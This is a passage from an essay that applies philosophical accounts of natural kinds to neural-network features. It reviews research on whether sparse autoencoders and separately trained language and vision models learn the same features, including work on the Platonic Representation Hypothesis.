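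Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, thinks that such counterexamples count against a common reading of Boyd, not against Boyd himself. He asks separately what distinguishes natural kinds from arbitrary categories and what holds a particular kind together. Boyd answers the first question by saying that natural kinds are suitable for induction and explanation. Property clusters explain what holds some kinds together, but not all. Electrons are a natural kind although no mechanism maintains their mass. Chartered accountants share some properties because they passed the same exams, but we may not want to call them a natural kind. For the French feature, we therefore need to show both that its properties have a common cause and that the category supports good inductions.

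### Shared history

Magnus also distinguishes two types of cluster. Members of a species are alike because they share a common origin, whereas bodies of water on different planets are alike because causes of the same type operated separately. The distinction applies to networks too. Two versions of Llama adapted from the same trained weights are like members of a species. Two networks trained from different seeds are more like water on two planets, except that they may have learned from the same text.

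Millikan thinks shared history makes many inductions reliable. Members of what she calls a historical kind are alike because they are copies of one another or of the same models, or because they developed in response to the same environment. Her examples include the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Workers built every Valiant from the same plan with the same or similar machines, so a mechanic who has seen several can predict which parts of the next will wear out. Members of an "eternal" kind, such as a chemical compound, are alike because of their intrinsic nature, wherever they come from.

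On this view, there could be a science of human psychology and one of Martian psychology, but no single science of both, unless the two species shared some history. Selection for the same function wouldn't be enough. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with similar motions but use quite different bones and muscles. Selection explains why they share this function, but gives us no reason to expect them to share anything else.

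If Millikan is right, the training objective can explain why the French feature promotes French words in many networks, but we shouldn't expect it to explain similarities in the feature's depth or in its relations to other features. Those would depend on shared data and on designs that developers copy from one another. Trott's networks had all of this in common, so we can't tell from his results how much of their agreement would remain without it.

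In *Reply to Boyd on "Historical Kinds and the 'Special Sciences'"*, Millikan says a natural kind needs a single principle that explains why any two members are alike, though the principle needn't explain the properties themselves. For example, we can know why a photocopy resembles the original without knowing what is on either page. She grants Boyd that many of his property clusters may have only eternal grounds.

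French is a poor test of why features are similar across networks, because the language is a product of copying. Even two networks trained on different French texts would share the history of the language. Edge detectors in image networks would be a better test. Researchers could train one network on photographs and another on scenes that a program draws from simple geometry. If edge detectors in both networks had the same relations to other features, such as curve detectors, the similarity would probably come from the way objects form edges in any scene, and we could expect it in networks whose training data shared no history with either of these two sets.

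## Do separate sparse autoencoders find the same features in one network?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) involves a random seed, so two SAEs trained on the same language model can learn different latents. But the language model's weights and activation vectors are the same in both cases, so whatever realises its French feature is the same too. Because the SAEs are two descriptions of one system, a disagreement between them is not evidence of multiple realisation.

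How often sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network disagree matters for comparisons between networks. If two SAEs trained on one network share only 40% of their latents, then a 40% overlap between SAEs trained on two different networks is no reason to think that the networks differ.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

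A latent's position in the dictionary is as arbitrary as a unit's number, so Paulo and Belrose matched the latents one to one, using the pairing that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

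A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. In this 768-dimensional layer, the best match among 32,768 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the two directions still differ, since about half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these "orphan" latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the second SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to odd characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the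 latent for country names.

The overlap also depended on the SAEs' design and training. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than "TopK" SAEs, which keep only the $K$ largest entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

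### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units have no smaller parts. They tested completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2. An added latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something already there.

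Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new relative to an SAE with 768 latents. One of the new latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents have parts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an existing one. The second SAE described each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". These decompositions are approximate, leaving about 45% of the variance in the original directions unexplained.

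The sparsity penalty encourages large SAEs to learn such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so that only one is active. The second description is sparser but contains no extra information.

Peng and colleagues did the opposite analysis, describing latents in small SAEs as mixtures of latents from a much larger one. For example, one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while an SAE with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the larger SAE's latents as closer to the basic units, whereas Leask and colleagues found that the latents of larger SAEs were made of simpler parts.

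Linear algebra allows both descriptions. If "blue square" is the sum of a blue direction and a square direction, then averaging "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" gives "blue" plus a component common to all the shapes. To decide which description fits the network, a researcher would have to test whether later layers respond to the colour alone or only to the combination.

### Splitting and absorption

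In feature splitting, a small SAE has one latent for a broad feature and a larger SAE has several latents for parts of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent is active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". The feature "starts with the letter L" then corresponds to a disjunction of two latents. This split does little harm, because it is easy to see what the two latents have in common.

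Absorption is harder to notice. One SAE on the same model has a latent that a researcher would naturally label "starts with S", because it is active on most tokens starting with "s", but it is inactive on the word "short". A latent specific to that word is active instead, and its direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating this second latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from it, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

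The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$, each of length 1, and both features are present at full strength whenever the word is "short". The SAE then has to reconstruct $a + b$, and two dictionaries can do so exactly:

| Second latent's direction | Activations on "short" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1 for the first latent and 1 for the second | $2\lambda$ |
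| $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 for the first latent and $\sqrt{2}$ for the second | $1.41\lambda$ |

Training favours the second dictionary, in which the first latent means "starts with S, but isn't the word 'short'". Chanin and colleagues got the same result in simulations where one feature occurred only with another. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered each one correctly. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

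In terms of latents, "starts with S" is therefore realised by a disjunction: the general latent is active, or the latent for "short" is, or another specific latent that has absorbed the feature is. This resembles the lists of unlike physical states that Fodor expected beneath psychological kinds. But a linear classifier trained on the same activation vectors identified first letters better than any of the SAEs, using a single direction per letter. In this case, the disjunction comes from the SAE's set of latents and not from the network.

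Peng and colleagues expect broad features that disappear through splitting to return as the dictionary grows further. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The best latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may have caused the splitting. They also found that about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained. This is compatible with the incompleteness that Leask and colleagues found, because a larger dictionary can keep most of the old latents while adding new ones.

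### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer

Comparing two SAEs shows whether a latent has a counterpart, but not how reliably it would reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and all saw the same data in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. This count divided by 95 estimates the latent's probability of reappearing.

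The mean probability of a latent reappearing was about 0.75, but latents varied widely, with 52.2% "stable" (reappearing at least 95% of the time) and 9.8% "unstable" (reappearing at most 5% of the time). This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies used different networks, layers, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

Unstable latents tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical constructions and meanings. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

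Gerasimov and colleagues then measured how much each group mattered by setting latents to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because stable latents are active more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction and only modestly affected the model's prediction of the next token, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. Part of the difference may be because stable latents were more often strongly active.

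The proportion of stable latents also depends on the type of SAE, even on the same layer of the same network. The table includes JumpReLU SAEs, which set entries below a learned threshold to zero.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
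| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

We therefore can't treat 52.2% as the share of GPT-2's features that are real. The ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations least accurately, so their agreement may partly reflect what they leave out. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, reduced instability without losing accuracy. They pooled the latents of several SAEs, selected those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialise a new SAE. With further training, some of these latents drifted toward less stable directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

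### Different directions in the same space

Two SAEs can disagree about every direction and still describe the same part of activation space. Suppose one SAE has three latents that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has these three:

$$b_1 = \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad b_2 = \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right), \quad b_3 = \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right)$$

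Each of these vectors has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other two, so together they span the whole space, as the axes do. But the cosine between any of them and any axis is 0.67 or −0.33, so a researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would report that the two SAEs share no features.

Rotating the axes 180° around the diagonal $(1, 1, 1)$ gives the vectors $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. If rotating all the activation vectors in the same way leaves their distribution unchanged, a dictionary made of the axes and one made of these vectors achieve exactly the same loss, and the seed determines which one training finds.

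If most activation vectors lie along the axes, the first dictionary is better. It can describe $(1, 0, 0)$ exactly with a single latent. The second would need activations of −⅓, ⅔ and ⅔, but an SAE's activations can't be negative. Its closest approximation uses only $b_2$ and $b_3$ and gives $(0.89, 0.22, 0.22)$.

Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents arise in the first way. They tested whether this was possible with simulated data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrestricted directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs still agreed on the plane more than they would by chance.

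In GPT-2, unstable latents also occupied a more limited region than stable ones. Unstable latents covered 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions and stable latents about 80%, by a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions spreads over. The main dimensions of the unstable region in one SAE accounted for the unstable latents of another almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on the others.

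However, 59% of 768 dimensions is about 450, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of the squared length of a random direction. Overlap between subspaces is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this chance level. In the three-dimensional example, any three independent vectors would have spanned the same space, so the agreement was uninformative. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their results show how instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises this way.

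### Whether more data would settle it

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data ends up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. Let $D_N$ contain the decoder directions of an SAE trained on $N$ activation vectors, and $D_{qN}$ those of an SAE trained on a fixed fraction $q$ of them. If $P$ stands for any reordering of the latents, then

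$$\min_P \lVert D_{qN} - D_N P \rVert_F \rightarrow 0 \quad \text{as } N \rightarrow \infty$$

and the same holds for the encoder directions. The theorem requires four conditions:

- Both SAEs have the same design and the same training objective.
- As the data grow, the average loss on each data set approaches the expected loss over all activation vectors.
- As the data grow, training comes close to the best dictionary for its data set.
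- All dictionaries that minimise the expected loss have the same directions, apart from their order.

In the proof, the first two conditions ensure that both SAEs minimise nearly the same loss. The third ensures that both get close to a minimum, and the fourth ensures that every minimum has the same directions. The two sets of directions must therefore be close.

The fourth condition, identifiability, is the doubtful one. It fails in the three-dimensional example when the data are symmetrical around the diagonal, because both sets of directions are equally good and no amount of data would make SAEs agree on one. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to training getting stuck in different local optima, which would violate the third condition. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the proportion of unstable latents fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10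 billion tokens. Either violation could explain why some latents remained unstable.

At smaller scales, more training data clearly help separate SAEs find the same features. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 50 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. "Same partner" means that a latent's encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE. "Strict match" also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

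| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of the SAE trained on 500 million, but most latents still had no strict match. Two SAEs can therefore do about equally well on standard tests without having the same latents. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, different seeds might have produced even less agreement.

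### Crowded regions and random networks

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents in crowded regions tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, as we might if directions within a shared space were largely arbitrary, since an SAE could divide up a crowded region in many ways. They measured crowding as a latent's mean cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Activation frequency ranked such pairs correctly only 61% of the time, and a combination of six statistics did so 87% of the time.

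A crowded latent could appear stable just because some direction in the other SAE is nearby. To check this, Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active. The median correlation between a stable latent's activations and those of its best match was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. The match therefore seems to be the same latent and not an arbitrary neighbour. Gerasimov and colleagues' account of latents that fail to reappear may still be right, but this result counts against explaining the stable ones in the same way. Lim and colleagues didn't test whether matched latents have the same effects on the model. Both groups also fed every SAE the same data in the same order, which probably made agreement easier.

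Networks with random weights provide a further control, because they haven't learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to try to identify the tokens that activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. When the researchers replaced every input token with fresh random noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

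A random network still turns each token into a consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents for particular tokens, and these latents are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A latent that is active only on "bonjour" could therefore be described accurately even in a network that had learned no French.

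Whether latents reappear across separate SAEs distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had descriptions that scored well.

### Artefacts, kinds or subspaces

Some latents may be artefacts of SAE training, as may the odd gaps that absorption leaves in others. That explanation doesn't fit the stable latents in GPT-2, which reappeared in nearly all of 95 retrainings and contributed far more to the model's predictions than the unstable ones. If the training method alone produced this agreement, it should also have appeared in the random network.

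The results support treating stable latents as candidates for kinds. Finding a stable latent in one SAE gives us good reason to expect a second SAE to have a matching latent that is active on the same tokens. In Slater's terms, some properties of the cluster reliably indicate others. But stability alone doesn't show that a latent corresponds to one feature of the network. In the example of "short", the sparsity penalty favours the same compound direction whatever the seed, so separate SAEs could all learn a latent that combines two features. Finding the same latent in SAEs with different designs would be stronger evidence, as would a test showing that the network doesn't use the two parts separately.

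When SAEs trained from different seeds find different directions with the same span, it makes more sense to generalise about the subspace. In the three-dimensional example, a claim about the effect of $b_1$ would apply to only one of the two SAEs, but a claim about removing all three dimensions would apply to both. This approach suits small structures, such as the two-dimensional circle for the days of the week. But the unstable region in GPT-2 covers more than half of the layer's dimensions, far too many for a single feature. At most, it contains many small subspaces that researchers have not yet separated.

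For the French feature, a researcher could train several SAEs of different designs on the same network and look for French latents that reappear in most of them. One SAE might have a general French latent while another divides the same inputs between latents for French news, recipes and contracts. If ablating the general latent has much the same effect on French text as ablating the three specific ones together, the two SAEs have probably found the same feature and divided it differently.

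## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

The universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed as a speculation in *Zoom In*, is that separately trained networks learn the same features. If it is true, researchers have some reason to expect a feature found in several networks to appear in the next one they examine.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways in which networks could be alike. Two networks may give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, hold the same information in their representations, or have individual components that do the same specialised job. Every rerun of a training process could, for example, produce a network that represents French without any of those networks having a unit that specialises in French.

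### Units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, made an early attempt to match units across networks. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then recorded every unit's activations on the validation images and looked for units in one network whose activations correlated with those of units in the same layer of another.

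Some pairs of units in the first layer matched almost perfectly, but 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

The result depends partly on the matching rule. Li and colleagues first matched each unit to its best counterpart in the other network, allowing repeats, and then required one-to-one pairs. Where the two rules gave different matches, the one-to-one match was often much worse. They suggest that one network might use six units for a set of face patterns and another five. The one-to-one rule would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks cover the same patterns.

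Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. A prediction needed 4.7 units on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units in the two networks therefore seem to span similar subspaces, even where no single units match. The method failed in the third to fifth layers, where predictions were poor even without the penalty. They couldn't tell whether the networks differed there or the fitting had gone wrong.

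Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search in language models, with a stricter baseline. They compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds on 100 million tokens of text. For each unit $i$ in the first model, they found the highest correlation $\rho_{ij}$ with any unit $j$ in each other model $m$. They then did the same after applying an approximately random rotation to the other model's layers, which gives the correlation $\bar\rho_{ij}$. The unit's excess correlation is the average difference:

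$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Each term is the best of many candidates, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the advantage of having many. Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in GPT2-medium qualified. The share was 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT2-small, though they had expected no such difference.

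The universal units were also unusual in being inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as we would expect of a unit that responds to one thing. Most had clear interpretations, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. A unit with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of universal units were still universal at later checkpoints. Silencing universal units significantly increased the loss.

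These low percentages are evidence against a science of individual units, but they are weak evidence about features, because even two layers that differ only by a rotation can have hardly any matching units. Researchers therefore need a comparison that doesn't depend on the unit axes.

### Latents in a transformer and a Mamba network

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared SAE latents in two language models with different designs. Pythia 160M is a transformer, which uses attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, while Mamba 130M carries information forward in a state of fixed size. Both were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

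Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of Pythia and Mamba, then ran a million tokens through the models. For each Pythia latent, they recorded the highest correlation between its activations and those of any Mamba latent. They repeated the search on more similar pairs to find out how much of the mismatch came from the SAEs or from the seed.

| Where they looked for a partner for each Pythia latent | Average best correlation |
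|---|---|
| Other SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The first row is the most important control. Even when separate SAEs are trained on the same network, their latents don't match perfectly, so 0.81 is a more realistic ceiling than 1. Changing the network's seed lowers the average by 0.05 from that ceiling, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by another 0.02. When Wang and colleagues compared the two models' units instead of their latents, they found almost no similarity.

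Individual latents vary around these averages. For 90% of Pythia latents, the best correlation in Mamba was between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher than the best correlation in the other Pythia. A latent that reappears after a change of seed can therefore be missing from Mamba or have a much weaker counterpart there.

The comparison also slightly favoured Mamba. Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so each Pythia latent had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba and 295,000 in the other Pythia. A larger pool can only raise the best correlation. The effect is probably small, because neighbouring layers tend to contain similar latents, but the difference of 0.02 is also small. The rule also let several Pythia latents share one Mamba partner. Wang and colleagues report that searching from Mamba to Pythia supports the same conclusion, as does a comparison with a third architecture, RWKV.

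Matching latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth. For example, a latent in layer 4 of Pythia was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba. Depth, one of the candidate properties in the cluster for French, therefore tends to recur across these two architectures.

Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, claims far closer agreement between Mamba 130M and the smaller Pythia 70M, with 99.98% of Mamba latents scoring near the top of an overlap measure. Separate SAEs trained on a single network usually agree much less than this, so the figure may be due more to the measure than to similarity between the models.

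### How the latents are arranged

Two latents from different networks can be active on the same tokens even if their directions relate differently to the other directions in each network. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether these relations also recur across models. They paired latents from two models by the correlation of their activations, then compared the relations among the paired latents' decoder directions in each model. Since the pairing doesn't use the directions, any agreement between these relations is additional evidence that the networks learn similar features.

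The comparison used two measures. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the dimensions with little variance, then finds the linear combinations of the remaining dimensions in each space that correlate most strongly across the pairs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between directions, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances between activation vectors, so unlike SVCCA it is sensitive to stretching.

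Lan and colleagues compared a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with one of Gemma 2 9B and found an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing. The two models' arrangements of features are therefore clearly related, but the similarity is mainly of a kind that remains when the space is stretched. A researcher who used the angles between features in the smaller model to predict interference in the larger one could often be wrong.

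These scores describe a minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs that shared a partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, they kept 7%, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. The filters are reasonable, because a latent without a counterpart has to be paired with an unrelated one. But the results show only that parts of the two spaces are arranged similarly, and the rest may not be.

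Lan and colleagues also tested groups of latents related to particular topics. SVCCA tends to give smaller groups higher scores, even when the latents are paired at random, so each group needs its own baseline.

| Topic | Models | Latent pairs | SVCCA score | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Pythia 70M and 160M | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Emotions | Pythia 70M and 160M | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
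| Countries | Pythia 70M and 160M | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Time | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Emotions | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

The last result could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). The arrangement of country latents may therefore recur in one family of models but not in another.

### One dictionary for four models

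All these studies train the SAEs separately and look for matches afterwards. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single SAE for four language models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with roughly a billion parameters. The models split text into different tokens, so the method first cuts each passage into stretches that end at the same point for all four.

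The models share a numbered list of latents, but each has its own encoder and decoder, so latent 500 has a different direction in each model. About half the time during training, the four encoders jointly determine which latents are active for a stretch of text. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model's encoder determines this alone, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. The loss measures how well each model's latent activations reconstruct the activation vectors of all four models, not only its own.

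When each model selected its own latents, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on one model each. The four models used most latents about equally. Each model independently selected 128 latents for a given stretch of text, and on average 59 of these were common to all four. The typical correlation between two models' activations of one latent was 0.785, 1.8 times what Ognev and colleagues got by matching separate SAEs.

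Part of this agreement arises because the training rewards it. To check how much depends on training the models together, Ognev and colleagues left out each model in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three and froze it. They then trained only an encoder and a decoder for the missing model. These explained 97.9% as much variance as the model's own SAE did on the same training budget, and the model's activations correlated with those of the other models as strongly as before. The method also worked for Qwen3.5 2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different form of attention. But the new encoder still learns to agree with the other models' selections, so this control removes only part of the problem.

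However, training alone can't account for the agreement. Activations from one model explained 73 to 79% of the variance in another's on new text, which would be impossible if the models represented unrelated things. Training can still affect which of several possible descriptions the dictionary gives. One network might represent colours and shapes separately, while another represents "blue square" and "red circle" as wholes. A dictionary of colours and shapes could describe both reasonably well, and the loss would favour it because it applies to both models. *SharedSAE* therefore gives good evidence that one dictionary can describe four models, and weaker evidence that each model's own features correspond to the dictionary's entries.

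### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that networks become more alike as they grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each image into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image, we find the $k$ images with the most similar vectors, and for its caption, the $k$ most similar captions. If $\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)$ are these two sets of neighbours for item $i$, the mutual nearest-neighbour score over $n$ items is

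$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\mathcal{N}^{a}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{b}_k(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ and found that better language models had higher scores with vision models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that similarity scores can rise with a network's size even if nothing else changes. One reason is that the CKA score unrelated activations get by chance rises with width, the number of units. With 1,024 inputs and a vision model 1,024 units wide, random activations with uncorrelated units would score about 0.50 against a language model of the same width and 0.67 against one with 8,192 units. The effect is smaller for real activations, which are more correlated. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its expected value by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, or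 about 0.01 here, regardless of width.

The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances to find a high score by luck, and a 12-layer model and an 80-layer model give 960.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They recompute the score for many such shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers, and find the value $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

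$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.25 if $\tau$ is 0.6, and 0.69 if $\tau$ is 0.02.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

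Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think that even this is too generous. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be nearest only because the collection contains nothing closer. Given a photograph of a car, both models might pick the few other vehicles. In a collection of millions, a vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model might pick captions about the same make of car.

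One test compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. In a collection of 1,024 items, the models shared on average 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours (a score of 0.135). With 15 million items, they shared 0.08 of ten (0.008), which is still far above chance but means they agreed on almost none of the closest neighbours. When the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 10,000 out of a million, agreement stayed about the same. Better language models tended to score higher, but this trend was much weaker in the large collection and levelled off for recent models.

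Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They think the neighbourhoods that survive Gröger and colleagues' calibration are also broad categories, because comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. Both groups think the full Platonic claim lacks support. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of input persisted as the collection grew, so this criticism doesn't apply to comparisons between two language models.

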